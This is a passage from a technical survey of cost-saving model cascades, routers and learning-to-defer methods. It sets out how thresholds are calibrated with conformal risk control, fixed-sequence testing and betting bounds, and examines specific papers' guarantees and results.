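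Kotte's results do not establish the paper's conclusion that calibration is the part of the pipeline most worth engineering. Isotonic regression never changes the order of two queries, except by creating ties, so a threshold on the calibrated probability keeps almost exactly the same answers as some threshold on the raw score. A competing method that used the same raw score cost 2.18 units, compared with 2.08 for Kotte's method, and that gap must come from where each method put its threshold. Calibrated probabilities are still useful for comparing scores from different models, or for weighing an error against the price of a call. They do not guarantee the target accuracy, because Kotte chose the threshold to meet that target on a validation set without allowing for sampling error.

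In this test, the large model's F1 was about the same on the deferred queries (0.928) as on all queries (0.932), so the small model's uncertainty was a reasonable guide to the gain from deferring. This may not hold for tasks other than narrow extraction.

### Routing before any model has answered

A router uses only the query, so it has none of the signals described so far. Uddin, Khider and Bauer (2026), in *Proactive Routing to Interpretable Surrogates with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees*, show that a router can still have a guarantee. They run both models on a set of training queries and label each query safe if the cheap model does acceptably well compared with the expensive one. They then train a simple classifier, the gate, to predict this label from the query. On separate calibration data, the operator looks for a gate threshold at which the Clopper–Pearson bound on the share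 of unsafe queries among those sent to the cheap model is at most α. This gives a high-probability guarantee on that share, which resembles relative loss but is computed over the queries sent to the cheap model instead of all queries.

Some limits are out of reach for a given gate. Let π be the share of all queries that are safe. At a given threshold, let TPR be the share of safe queries that the gate sends to the cheap model, and FPR the share of unsafe queries that it sends there. The failure rate among routed queries is

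(1 − π)·FPR / [(1 − π)·FPR + π·TPR],

and rearranging shows that it is at most α exactly when

TPR / FPR ≥ C, where C = (1 − π)(1 − α) / (π·α).

If 90% of queries are safe and the limit is 5%, C is about 2.1, so the gate must pass safe queries at least 2.1 times as often as unsafe ones. If C is 1 or less, the small model can take everything. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, ranking queries by their probability of being safe gives the highest TPR for any given FPR, so a gate should estimate that probability. An operator can calculate C before building a gate and drop the idea if C is very high.

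The search for a threshold starts with the loosest and tightens until one passes, without correcting for the number it tries, so the chance of choosing a bad threshold can exceed δ. Uddin and colleagues defend this as fixed-sequence testing, but that method must stop at the first failure, and their search continues past failures. Starting from the strictest threshold and loosening until the first failure would be valid. In tests on 35 tabular datasets with a failure-rate limit of 10% and δ = 0.10, the measured rate exceeded the limit in 7 of the 34 cases in which the gate routed anything. This result isn't reassuring, but it doesn't prove that the bound failed, because the guarantee also counts cases with no routing as successes and each test set had only about 300 rows.

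Uddin and Bauer (2026) tried the method on language models in *Conformal LLM Routing with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees*, a student workshop paper at the 2026 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics. The gate divided queries between two models from 2023, Mixtral-8x7B and GPT-4. GPT-4 cost about 25 times as much as Mixtral. A query counted as unsafe only if Mixtral was wrong and GPT-4 was right.

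| | GSM8K (school mathematics) | MMLU (exam questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on failures among routed queries | 30% | 20% |
| Share of queries sent to Mixtral | 36.7% | 90.3% |
| Failures among those | 28.0% | 19.1% |
| Failures if Mixtral answered everything | 35.4% | 21.6% |
| C | 1.28 | 1.10 |

The gate met both limits, while a threshold tuned on validation data without a statistical margin had a 31.7% failure rate on GSM8K, which exceeded the limit. But each result comes from a single split of the data, and the limits are loose. Compared with using Mixtral for everything, the gate lowered the failure rate by about 7 points on GSM8K and 2.5 on MMLU. A limit of 10% on GSM8K would raise C to 4.9, and the gate would probably have had to send nearly everything to GPT-4, because it ranked a random safe GSM8K query above a random unsafe one only 58% of the time. The text of a query seems to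 be a fairly weak predictor of which model will answer it correctly.

### Calling several models at once

A router that is unsure which model to pick can pick several. Hao, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *RACER*, start from any router that scores each model in a pool, and call every model whose score passes a threshold. They then combine the answers, for instance by majority vote. Loosening the threshold can only add models, so the all-miss risk, the probability that none of the called models is right, can only fall. With n calibration queries, the operator takes the strictest threshold at which

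(number of queries that every called model gets wrong + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

For 1,000 calibration queries and a 5% limit, that allows 49 misses. The guarantee holds in expectation. Hao and colleagues also let the system abstain, and count abstention as correct when every model in the pool would have failed.

With seven open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, the best version averaged 62.1% accuracy over four benchmarks. The best router alone averaged 60.9% and the best single model 57.1%. Some of the gain over the router comes from using extra compute to generate more than one answer per query.

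RACER scores each model separately, so it can waste calls on models that fail on the same queries. Suppose that, out of 1,000 queries, model A misses 150, model B misses 160 and model C misses 300. If A and B had similar training, they might share 130 misses, compared with about 24 if their misses were independent. A and C might share only 60. Calling A and B, the two strongest models, would then leave a 13% risk that both miss a query, compared with 6% for A and C.

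*CopRoute* (Kasa, Kasa and Gupta, 2026) first lists the model that answers the most queries in a design set, then repeatedly adds the model that answers the most of those still missed. For each new query, the system works down the list until the product of the models' predicted failure probabilities falls below a calibrated cutoff. Across ten datasets, this needed a median of 24% fewer calls than one version of RACER at the same certified risk. On MuSR, a reasoning test with a pool of 100 models, it needed 12.7 calls per query instead of 44.6 at a 10% risk limit. Correcting the product for correlated failures did not help, so the gain came from the order of the list.

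A low all-miss risk means that at least one of the collected answers is usually right, but the system must still identify it. On MMLU with a 10% limit, CopRoute's final answers were right 81.0% of the time and cost $1.90 per thousand queries, while the best single model was right 81.4% of the time and cost $1.43. The guarantee is therefore most useful where a reliable check exists, such as running a program against its tests. Whether a limit can be met also depends on the pool of models. On MBPP, a set of programming tasks, all eleven models failed on the same 13.4% of queries, so no way of choosing among them could meet a 10% limit without abstaining.

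### What a poor signal costs

A poor signal increases deferral and cost, but a properly calibrated guarantee still holds. Calibration counts how many wrong answers get past a threshold, and that count is valid whatever the score measures. Suppose the score in the example were pure noise. The small model would be wrong on 16.8% of the answers it kept at any threshold. If the operator had promised a conditional error of 5%, no threshold would pass, and every query would go to the large model. If the promise were an accepted-error risk of 2%, the small model could keep about 12% of the answers, because 12% × 16.8% is about 2%. The cascade would then cost about 9,800 units, compared with 5,000 with the original score and 10,000 for the large model alone.

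How well the score ranks queries matters more for cost than whether its values are accurate probabilities. When Uddin and colleagues recalibrated their gates, the average gap between predicted and observed rates fell from 0.18 to 0.06, but the share of queries going to the cheap model changed by at most 2.5 percentage points.

The operator must fix the signal before looking at the calibration labels, and must recalibrate when applying it to a new task. Kasa and colleagues tested lists of models ordered for one dataset on another. Most transfers added a few extra calls per query, but those to MuSR added 24 to 43. Recalibrating the cutoff on the new dataset preserved the guarantee in every case, while keeping the old cutoff raised the all-miss risk.

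## Setting the threshold for a single hand-off

After choosing the two models, the score and the error rate to bound, the operator only has to set the threshold. A looser threshold saves more money, but the calibration data limit how loose it can be. Suppose the operator of the example cascade lists six thresholds in advance and checks how each would have performed on the 1,000 calibration queries.

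| Threshold | Accepted | Wrong | Observed conditional error | Upper bound (95%) | Cost in units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 150 | 2 | 1.3% | 4.1% | 9,500 |
| 0.90 | 300 | 6 | 2.0% | 3.9% | 8,000 |
| 0.85 | 450 | 12 | 2.7% | 4.3% | 6,500 |
| 0.80 | 600 | 18 | 3.0% | 4.4% | 5,000 |
| 0.75 | 700 | 28 | 4.0% | 5.4% | 4,000 |
| 0.70 | 800 | 45 | 5.6% | 7.2% | 3,000 |

The 0.80 row describes the cascade from the earlier sections. Each upper bound is the Clopper–Pearson bound for its row alone, so the operator still needs a valid way to choose among the rows.

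### Testing from the strictest threshold

To promise a conditional error of at most α with confidence 1 − δ, the operator can proceed as follows.

1. Before looking at any calibration labels, fix α, δ and a list of thresholds, ordered from strictest to loosest.
2. At the first threshold, count the accepted answers and the wrong ones among them, and compute the Clopper–Pearson bound.
3. If the bound is at most α, move to the next threshold and repeat. If it is higher, stop.
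4. Use the last threshold that passed. If none passed, send every query to the large model.

With α = 5% and δ = 0.05, the first four thresholds pass. The fifth fails because its bound is 5.4%, although its observed error rate of 4.0% is within the limit. The operator stops there and sets the threshold to 0.80.

This is called fixed-sequence testing. *Recommendation Systems with Distribution-Free Reliability Guarantees* (2022) uses it to decide how many items to recommend and credits it to a 2003 paper by Wiens. *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) made it part of a general method for calibrating models.

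The five tests need no correction for multiple testing, even though each has a 5% chance of error. A threshold is bad if its true error rate exceeds α. Let B be the first bad threshold on the list. B depends only on the list and the true error rates, not on the calibration sample. Every threshold before B is good, and the procedure cannot get past B unless B passes its test, so it can end on a bad threshold only if B passes. A bad threshold passes its test with probability at most δ, so the whole procedure fails with probability at most δ, however long the list is.

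The Bonferroni correction would instead split δ equally among the six thresholds, so each test would run at δ/6 = 0.0083. Only the 0.90 threshold would pass, and the cascade would cost 8,000 units rather than 5,000.

The proof does not assume that the error rate rises as the threshold loosens, since conditional error can move either way. If a strict threshold does worse than a looser one, the operator may stop too early and lose some savings, but the guarantee still holds. To reduce that loss, Angelopoulos and colleagues allow several starting points on the list and divide δ among them. Zeighami, Shankar and Parameswaran (2025), in *Cut Costs, Not Accuracy*, instead let the search continue past a fixed number of failures η, but each threshold must then be tested at the stricter level δ/(η + 1). *Trust or Escalate*, a cascade of language models that judge other models' answers, runs a fixed-sequence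 test for each judge.

### How much data a promise needs

If none of n accepted answers is wrong, the binomial bound is at most α when

(1 − α)ⁿ ≤ δ, or n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − α).

At 95% confidence, a 5% limit takes 59 accepted answers and a 1% limit takes 299. Each error raises the requirement.

| Wrong answers seen | Accepted answers needed for 5% | Accepted answers needed for 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 |
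| 1 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 124 | 628 |
| 3 | 153 | 773 |

The operator has to label more queries than the table shows, because the table counts only accepted answers. If the strictest threshold accepts 15% of traffic, getting 59 accepted answers takes labelling about 400 queries, and getting 299 takes labelling about 2,000.

Planning for zero errors is also optimistic. A model with a true error rate of 2% is well within a 5% limit, but it has only a 30% chance of getting 59 answers in a row right. The closer the true rate is to the limit, the more data it takes to tell them apart. Certifying a 5% limit takes about 340 accepted answers if the observed error rate is 3%, and about 1,300 if it is 4%.

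### Adding one imaginary error

An operator who can accept a guarantee that holds on average can use a simpler procedure, conformal risk control (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022), which suits accepted-error risk.

1. Fix the limit α and the scoring rule.
2. At each threshold, count m, the number of the n calibration queries that the small model would accept and get wrong.
3. Use the loosest threshold at which (m + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α. If there is none, send every query to the large model.

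With a 2% limit, the threshold of 0.80 in the example passes because 19/1,001 is 1.9%, and 0.75 fails because 29/1,001 is 2.9%. The check allows 19 errors in total, so a finer list of thresholds might have let the operator go slightly below 0.80.

To see why this works, suppose we add the next live query to the calibration set, making n + 1 queries. Let t be the loosest threshold at which the share of accepted errors among these queries is at most α. This threshold depends only on which queries are in the set, not on their order. Under exchangeability, the live query is equally likely to be any one of them, so at t it is an accepted error with probability at most α. The operator cannot compute t without the live query's label, so the check counts that query as an error, which is the worst case. The resulting threshold is at least as strict as t. Since tightening the threshold can only remove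 accepted errors, the risk at the chosen threshold is also at most α.

The imaginary error adds only a small margin. With 1,000 queries and a 2% limit, this check allows 19 errors where a plain point estimate would allow 20, so the true risk will exceed 2% for many individual calibration sets. To be 95% confident that the risk at the chosen threshold is within the limit, the operator can apply fixed-sequence testing to the same counts. The upper bound on accepted-error risk is 1.9% for 12 errors in 1,000 and 2.7% for 18, so the test stops at a threshold of 0.85. This stronger guarantee increases the cascade's total from 5,000 units to 6,500.

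The method also works for graded losses. The operator sums the losses, adds the largest possible loss for one query, and divides by n + 1. The method requires that no query's loss rise as the threshold tightens. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that without this condition the true risk can come arbitrarily close to the maximum loss, whatever limit the operator set.

Conditional error does not meet the condition that a stricter threshold never raises the loss. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) rewrites a limit of α on conditional error as a loss of 1 for an accepted wrong answer, 0 for an accepted right answer and α for a deferral. The average loss is at most α exactly when conditional error is at most α. But a stricter threshold can turn an accepted right answer into a deferral, which raises that query's loss from 0 to α.

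The correction depends on how stable the chosen threshold is. Let K be the largest number of places the threshold moves in the ranking of queries by score when any one query is removed. The guarantee on the average loss weakens by 2 · max(α, 1 − α) · E[K]/(n + 1). With 1,000 queries, a 5% limit (α = 0.05) and an average K of 5, that is about 0.95 percentage points. Angelopoulos applies this correction directly to conditional error, but converting the average loss back into conditional error means dividing by the share of queries accepted. If the small model accepts 60%, the correction grows to about 1.6 points. K also has to be estimated by resampling the calibration data, so the result is less firm than a binomial bound.

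*Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (Aldirawi, Li and Guo, 2026) gives a general but even looser result, in which the excess over the limit is of order √(log M / n) for M thresholds and n queries. For 20 thresholds and 1,000 queries, that expression is 5.5 percentage points, which is larger than a 5% limit itself. For conditional error, fixed-sequence testing is the safer choice.

### Buying labels one at a time

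Both procedures assume that the labels already exist. If each label requires a call to the large model, the operator would prefer to collect them one by one and stop as soon as the evidence is sufficient. A betting bound allows this, but the binomial bound doesn't, because checking after every label amounts to running many tests.

A hypothetical gambler starts with $1 and bets that the small model's accuracy is above a target T. Before seeing each label, the gambler picks a stake c between 0 and 1/T. A right answer multiplies the gambler's money by 1 + c(1 − T), and a wrong one multiplies it by 1 − cT. If the true accuracy is T or lower, no bet is favourable, so the expected amount never rises above $1. The probability that the gambler's money ever reaches 1/δ dollars is then at most δ. With δ = 0.05, the operator can check after every label and certify the threshold as soon as the gambler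 has $20.

For a target of 95%, the largest possible stake multiplies the money by 1/0.95 for each right answer. The money reaches $20 after 59 right answers in a row, the same number as before, but one wrong answer leaves the gambler with nothing. With a stake of 0.5, the gambler keeps some money after an error, but reaching $20 takes 122 right answers if there are no errors, and about 26 more for each error. Zeighami and colleagues use a formula by Waudby-Smith and Ramdas that sets the stake from the variance of the labels so far, so the gambler bets more when the results have been consistent.

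BARGAIN processes a fixed collection of documents with a cheap model (the proxy) and an expensive one (the oracle), whose answers count as correct. The user sets a target for agreement with the oracle. BARGAIN then takes 20 candidate thresholds, spaced evenly through the ranking of documents by score, and starts with the strictest. It draws random documents from those above the threshold and has the oracle label them until the threshold passes the betting test. Then it moves to the next threshold, reusing labels where it can. If agreement above a threshold looks too close to the target to settle with few labels, BARGAIN stops and uses the last threshold that passed. Sampling above each threshold puts the labels where they are needed, because a random sample of the whole collection has few documents above a strict threshold. The draws also come from the collection the user wants processed,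 so the user doesn't have to assume that future traffic will resemble the sample.

Zeighami and colleagues compared BARGAIN with a simple method based on Hoeffding's inequality and with SUPG, an earlier system that draws one sample weighted by the proxy's scores and uses a normal approximation to set the threshold. Because of this approximation, SUPG's guarantee holds only as the sample size approaches infinity. The table shows the percentage of oracle calls each method avoided on four language tasks, with GPT-4o-mini as the proxy, GPT-4o as the oracle, a 90% target and δ = 0.1.

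| Task | Hoeffding | SUPG | BARGAIN, one threshold | BARGAIN, one per class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game reviews | 0.0 | 3.2 | 41.8 | 36.7 |
| Court opinions | 0.0 | 24.4 | 48.0 | 58.6 |
| Film scripts | 6.8 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 11.1 |
| Wikipedia discussions | 0.0 | 4.4 | 48.1 | 42.9 |

Hoeffding's inequality did badly because it adds the same margin whether or not the results vary. With 50 labels and δ = 0.1, the margin is 15 points, so even 50 right answers out of 50 would not be enough to certify 90% accuracy. On four older datasets, where the classifiers were not language models, BARGAIN with one threshold per class avoided between 76% and nearly 100% of oracle calls. Over all eight datasets, it avoided 65% on average, compared with 35% for SUPG.

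These figures exclude the cost of running the proxy. GPT-4o-mini costs less than a fifteenth as much as GPT-4o, so running it on everything reduces the saving by up to 7 percentage points. SUPG was designed to find rare documents under a fixed budget. Zeighami and colleagues adapted it to accuracy targets themselves and gave it the best of ten budgets.

SUPG's weaker guarantee can matter in practice. In a deliberately difficult test, the researchers relabelled about 100 low-scoring images as matches and set a target of finding 90% of all matches. SUPG missed the target in more than 75% of runs, although δ allowed failure in only 10%. The simpler version of BARGAIN met the target in every run, but the version that gives useful results when matches are rare relaxes the guarantee, because it may ignore matches in score ranges where they are sparse. Zeighami and colleagues prove that any method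 that samples high scores more often and guarantees the target on every possible dataset must make some such concession.

### Deciding when a model should think

The two answerers can be versions from one model family, with long reasoning switched off in one and on in the other. *PAC Reasoning* lets the non-thinking version answer first and keeps its answer if an uncertainty score U is below a threshold u; otherwise the thinking version answers. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", which means that the loss is small with high probability.

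For questions with checkable answers, the loss is relative loss with the thinking version as the reference model, so it is 1 if only the non-thinking version is wrong and 0 otherwise. The risk is the average of

loss × 1{U < u}

over all queries, where the second factor is 1 if the system keeps the quick answer and 0 if it doesn't. Raising u keeps more quick answers, and each adds either zero or a positive amount, so the risk can only rise. This would not be true of the net change in errors, where a quick answer that corrected the thinking version's mistake would count as −1.

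The theorem covers thresholds u₁ < u₂ < … fixed in advance. It assumes that the operator has an upper bound on the risk at each threshold, and that each bound individually holds with probability 1 − δ. The operator raises u until a bound first exceeds the limit ε, then goes back one step. By the same argument about the first bad threshold, the risk at the chosen threshold is at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. If the bound at u₁ already exceeds ε, the model thinks on every input.

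The bound used in the experiments is weaker than the theorem requires. To save computation during calibration, the method draws queries at random from the calibration set, runs the thinking version on about half of the draws, and doubles each loss it finds. It then adds a margin based on the normal approximation. This margin covers the error from drawing within the calibration set, but not the error that arises because the set is itself a sample of all traffic. The paper acknowledges this gap. For a rare loss and the paper's settings, the two errors are about equally large, so a threshold at the limit could pass about 12% of the time instead of 5%. The paper also gives a version based on Hoeffding's inequality, which is safer but would save less.

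The experiments used two 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 models from 2025, with δ = 0.05 and 100 random splits of each dataset. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, the limit was 3% and the average loss was 2.1%. The system used thinking on 21% of the problems and saved 38% of tokens. On the ZebraLogic puzzles, the limit was 8%, the average loss was 6.2%, and the system saved 23% of tokens. These savings account for the tokens wasted on discarded quick answers, but not for the tokens used for calibration. They also varied a lot between splits, with a standard deviation of 23 percentage points on MATH-500, so a team that calibrates once on a few hundred problems could save far more or far less than 38%.

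### Passing on a shortlist

In the cascades described so far, the large model starts again from the original query. In *Conformal Arbitrage* (Overman and Bayati, 2025), the first model also narrows the options. This primary model scores every possible action, and the system keeps the actions whose scores are within λ of the best score. If only one action is left, the system takes it. Otherwise, a more careful guardian model or a person chooses from the shortlist.

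Suppose the primary model scores four answers at 0.62, 0.55, 0.30 and 0.05. With λ = 0.05, only the first answer remains, so the guardian never runs. With λ = 0.10, the guardian chooses between the first two, so it cannot choose the third even if the third is right.

The loss is the guardian's score for the best action overall minus its score for the best action on the shortlist. A larger λ can only lengthen the shortlist, so this loss never rises as λ grows, and conformal risk control applies. The operator picks the smallest λ at which the sum of the calibration losses plus 1, divided by n + 1, is at most α.

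Overman and Bayati first tested this on 684 multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions. GPT-4.1 nano was the primary model and GPT-4.1 was the guardian. They counted a loss whenever the guardian would have been right but the shortlist left out its answer, so α limits the drop in accuracy compared with using the guardian alone. They calibrated on 400 questions and averaged the results over 30 random splits.

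| Policy | Accuracy | Cost per 1,000 questions | Questions sent to the guardian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary alone | 55.9% | $0.03 | 0% |
| α = 0.25 | 62.1% | $0.19 | 28% |
| α = 0.10 | 76.6% | $0.41 | 62% |
| α = 0.05 | 80.6% | $0.52 | 79% |
| Guardian alone | 83.3% | $0.62 | 100% |

The accuracy drop stayed within α in each case, but the savings were modest. At α = 0.05 the system cost 16% less than the guardian alone and lost 2.7 points of accuracy. It also did only slightly better than choosing a model at random for the same money. It was 3.1 points better at α = 0.10 but 1.1 points worse at α = 0.25. GPT-4.1 nano's scores evidently predicted its mistakes poorly. Giving the guardian all four options instead of the shortlist raised accuracy by a few points and cost by about 10%.

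The second test, on safety, used 3,552 prompts from the PKU-SafeRLHF dataset. Each prompt came with two replies, and the more helpful reply was also the more harmful one. GPT-4.1 scored helpfulness, and the guardian chose the reply that human annotators had rated less severe. The measured average safety loss stayed within every limit tested, from 0.1 to 0.6. The system also chose the more helpful reply more often than random switching did at the same level of harm. But this guardian read the annotators' labels directly, so it was never wrong about which reply was safer. A real guardian model would make mistakes, which the guarantee does not cover.

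Overman and Bayati describe the guarantee as a limit on the long-run frequency of bad events. This description is too strong for a system calibrated once, because conformal risk control bounds risk only in expectation.

### Leaving a network early

A single network can also act as a cascade if it is an early-exit network. Several of its layers have their own output and serve as stages, and the network stops at the first of these whose confidence reaches a threshold. Continuing to the next stage takes less computation than in an ordinary cascade, because the next layer builds on the work already done instead of starting over from the input, as a larger model would.

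*Fast yet Safe* (Jazbec, Timans and colleagues, 2024) sets one shared threshold for all layers. It defines risk as the loss at the exit layer minus the loss at the final layer. This difference can be negative for a single input, because networks sometimes reach the right answer early and then change it. On ImageNet, with 100 calibration images and a limit of 5 points of lost accuracy, conformal risk control cut the number of layers used by about 61%, averaged over four networks. A high-probability bound with δ = 0.1 cut it by about 46%. The gap between the two methods was smaller with 1,000 images.

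Because the loss can be negative, one input's loss may rise when the threshold tightens, which violates the condition for conformal risk control. Jazbec and colleagues argue that it is enough if the average loss never rises as the threshold tightens, but this is not true in general. Suppose the true risk is 50% at each of a million thresholds, but which inputs go wrong changes at random from one threshold to the next. The true risk never rises, so their condition holds. With only 100 calibration images, though, some threshold will almost certainly look far better than 50% by luck, and the check will select such a threshold. Real networks are much less erratic, since neighbouring thresholds give nearly the same exits, and in the experiments the average risk stayed within the limits. But the check's guarantee on average is unproven in this setting.

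Their high-probability method does not have this problem. It starts from the strictest threshold and stops at the first failure, as fixed-sequence testing does. On text summarisation it saved more computation than CALM, an earlier early-exit language model calibrated with *Learn then Test*, so Jazbec and colleagues recommend their method over *Learn then Test*. Both methods search in the same order, so the gain probably comes from the betting bound that Jazbec and colleagues use, which takes negative losses into account. Fixed-sequence testing could use that bound too.

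### How calibration goes wrong

A fixed-sequence test for conditional error can fail at the first step if the strictest threshold accepts too few answers. Suppose the operator had started the list at 0.99, where the small model keeps ten answers, all of them right. Zero errors in ten gives an upper bound of 26%, so the test stops and every query goes to the large model, although 0.80 would have passed. In one study of hospital alarms in intensive care, a test that moved from strict thresholds to loose ones certified nothing. In an image experiment with a 15% limit and δ = 0.1, Angelopoulos and colleagues dropped every threshold that accepted fewer than 25 images. A minimum of 25 was enough for that limit, which 15 answers with no errors can certify, but a 5% limit at 95% confidence needs at least 59.

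A simple precaution is to look at the scores of some unlabelled traffic first and start the list at a threshold that should accept well over the minimum. The problem does not arise for accepted-error risk, because deferred queries count as evidence too. Ten accepted answers with no errors among 1,000 queries give a bound of 0.3%.

The opposite mistake is to choose the threshold after seeing the results. If an operator scans the table, notices that 0.90 has the lowest bound and starts the test there, the labels have determined the order and the proof no longer applies. It also fails if the operator continues after a failure, or tries new scores on the same data until something passes. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) gives the chance of at least one false pass in M tests as 1 − (1 − δ)ᴹ. For 20 independent tests of bad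 thresholds at δ = 0.05, that is 64%. Tests on the same queries overlap, so the true chance is lower, but it can still be well above 5%. An operator who wants to explore can split the labelled data, choose a score and an order on one part, and run the test once on the other.

The most common mistake is probably to set the threshold from a point estimate with no margin. *PAC Reasoning* tested this as a baseline, picking the loosest threshold whose average calibration loss was within the limit. The baseline used the same uncertainty score as the method with a margin, but its average loss on new questions exceeded the limit on both MATH-500 (3.5% against a limit of 3%) and ZebraLogic (9.6% against a limit of 8%). It also saved many more tokens than the method with a margin (62% against 38% on MATH-500), so it looks better if the loss isn't checked.

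A margin based on the normal approximation can fail in a similar way when errors are rare, because it estimates the spread of the losses from the sample. If the first five accepted answers are all correct, the estimated spread is zero, so the upper bound on conditional error is 0%, while the exact binomial bound is 45%.

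## Training a deferral rule and capping how often it defers

In most of the cascades described so far, the operator starts with two finished models and chooses a score and a threshold. In learning to defer, a designer instead trains the deferral rule on examples, and can also train the small model to suit the larger model or person that answers the deferred queries. Researchers in this field call that larger model or person the "expert".

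Madras, Pitassi and Zemel introduced the setting in *Predict Responsibly* (2018). Earlier work on abstention gave every rejected input the same penalty, however well the next decision-maker would handle it. *Predict Responsibly* replaced that penalty with the expert's actual loss on the input. The two approaches are equivalent if the expert does equally well on every input. In the paper's example, a model that detects melanoma is unreliable on a form without pigment, but it should still answer if the doctor is even less accurate on that form.

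### The target loss and the best rule

Let h(x) be the model's answer to query x, m the expert's answer and y the right one, and let r(x) be 1 if the rule defers and 0 if it doesn't. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, set the target as

L(h, r) = P(h(x) ≠ y and r(x) = 0) + P(m ≠ y and r(x) = 1).

This is the final error of a two-stage cascade. The designer can add a fee for each deferral. Without one, the loss is lowest when the model picks the most probable answer and the rule defers whenever

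maxₖ P(y = k | x) ≤ P(m = y | x),

that is, whenever the expert is at least as likely to be right. This is the best rule for two fixed models with the price of a call set to zero. But in learning to defer the designer can also train h, which matters if the model is too small to do well on everything.

Suppose 600 of 1,000 queries are legal and 400 are technical, and the expert is right on 98% of the legal ones and 70% of the technical ones. A small model trained alone gets 85% of each kind right. If the rule sends all the legal queries to the expert, the expert makes 12 errors and the model makes 60, for a total of 72. Training the model as part of the cascade might raise its accuracy to 95% on technical queries and lower it to 60% on legal ones. The cascade would then make 12 + 20 = 32 errors, even though the model's accuracy on all queries would drop from 85% to 74%.

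### A loss that training can minimise

The target counts mistakes, so it changes in jumps. A tiny change to a network's parameters usually changes no decision, which leaves gradient descent with no direction to follow. Designers therefore train on a surrogate, a smooth loss whose minimum should lead to the same decisions as minimizing the target.

Mozannar and Sontag treat deferral as an extra class. The network gives a score gₖ(x) to each possible answer and a score g_⊥(x) to deferral, and the softmax function turns the scores into shares that add up to one:

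sₖ(x) = exp(gₖ(x)) / Σⱼ exp(gⱼ(x)),

where the sum includes deferral. The surrogate for one training example is

L_CE = −log s_y(x) − 1{m = y} · log s_⊥(x).

The first term raises the share of the right answer, and the second raises the share of deferral only if the expert got this example right. After training, the cascade defers when deferral has the largest share.

For example, a query might have three possible answers with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, and an expert who is right 80% of the time. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, each share settles at the corresponding probability divided by 1 + 0.8, so the answers get 33%, 17% and 6%, and deferral gets 44%. The cascade therefore defers, which is the right decision because the expert is more likely to be correct (80%) than the most probable answer (60%).

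*Principled Approaches for Learning to Defer with Multiple Experts* (2023) extends this to several experts by giving each its own deferral class:

L = ℓ(y) + Σⱼ (1 − cⱼ) · ℓ(expert j).

Here ℓ(k) is −log sₖ(x) or another standard classification loss, and cⱼ is the penalty for consulting expert j on this example, for instance 1 if the expert is wrong and 0 if right. With one expert and the logarithmic loss, the formula is the Mozannar–Sontag surrogate.

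### What consistency does and does not promise

A surrogate is consistent (or Bayes-consistent) if minimising it over all possible functions, with unlimited data, gives the best rule for the target loss. Mozannar and Sontag proved that their surrogate is consistent. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) studies systems that choose an expert and also decide whether to give that expert extra information. For these systems, multiplying a loss for one choice by a loss for the other can produce an inconsistent surrogate. Suppose one expert has an expected target loss of 0.10 without the information and 0.90 with it, while another has 0.20 either way. The best choice is the first expert without the information. But one version of the product loss scores each expert by twice the square root of the product of its two expected losses,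 which gives 0.60 for the first and 0.40 for the second. Because lower scores are better, training settles on the second expert, however much data is available.

Consistency rules out this kind of failure, but real networks have limited capacity and finite data. Mozannar and Sontag used linear models to simulate 200 problems, each with two groups of inputs and an expert who was as accurate as possible on one group. Their consistent loss only matched a simpler method that trains the model and a predictor of the expert's accuracy separately, then compares their confidence. A variant of the loss that ignored the correct label on training examples the expert got right was on average 6.4 percentage points more accurate than the simpler method, although the consistency theorem does not cover it. This variant let the model concentrate on the group that the expert handled badly.

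Realizable consistency is a requirement aimed at limited models. It requires that minimising the surrogate find a rule with no errors whenever some rule of the type being trained makes none. Researchers showed in 2023 that the Mozannar–Sontag loss lacks this property. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) addressed the problem of finding losses with both kinds of consistency, and Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025) extended the solution to several experts. Their loss replaces the logarithm with a linear function of the shares. Realizable consistency is useful, but few real tasks have a rule that never errs.

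None of this determines the resulting rule's error rate or deferral rate. Mao and colleagues compared their loss with two earlier consistent losses on SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers. Two simulated experts each recognised three of the ten digits perfectly. The last column uses the prices from the earlier example, 1 unit for the model and 10 for an expert.

| Loss | Accuracy | Images the model kept | Cost per image |
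|---|---|---|---|
| From 2023 | 95.9% | 65% | 4.5 |
| From 2024 | 95.8% | 79% | 3.1 |
| From 2025 | 96.1% | 27% | 8.3 |

The accuracies are nearly the same, but the most expensive rule costs more than twice as much as the cheapest. Training penalized only errors, so nothing discouraged calls on images that the model could have classified on its own. A penalty for each call would discourage them, but the designer would still have to measure the resulting deferral rate.

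An earlier experiment by Mozannar and Sontag shows a similar tradeoff. The expert was a simulated human annotator who labelled 95.2% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. With their loss, the cascade reached 96.3% accuracy, and the model classified 52% of the images without deferring. Training the two parts separately gave 95.1% accuracy, no better than the annotator alone, but the model classified 79% of the images without deferring.

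Some theorems do put numbers on consistency. For a standard surrogate that trains only the deferral rule, Montreuil and colleagues prove that

excess cost of the rule ≤ 2√(C · excess surrogate loss),

where C is the largest possible cost of one decision and each excess is measured from the lowest achievable value. With C = 1, guaranteeing a rule within 1 percentage point of the best would require a surrogate loss within 0.000025 of its minimum. An operator can't check this, because the minimum is unknown. Even if the condition held, the result would only compare the rule with the best possible one, whose error rate is also unknown.

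### Adding a rule to a finished model

Training the model and the rule together is called one-stage training. Retraining a large pretrained model is often too expensive, and many operators use models they cannot retrain. Two-stage training keeps the model fixed and learns only the rule. For a small model with cost c_S and a large one with cost c_L, Mao and colleagues use a surrogate that can be written as

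L = c_S · log(1 + e⁻ˢ) + c_L · log(1 + eˢ),

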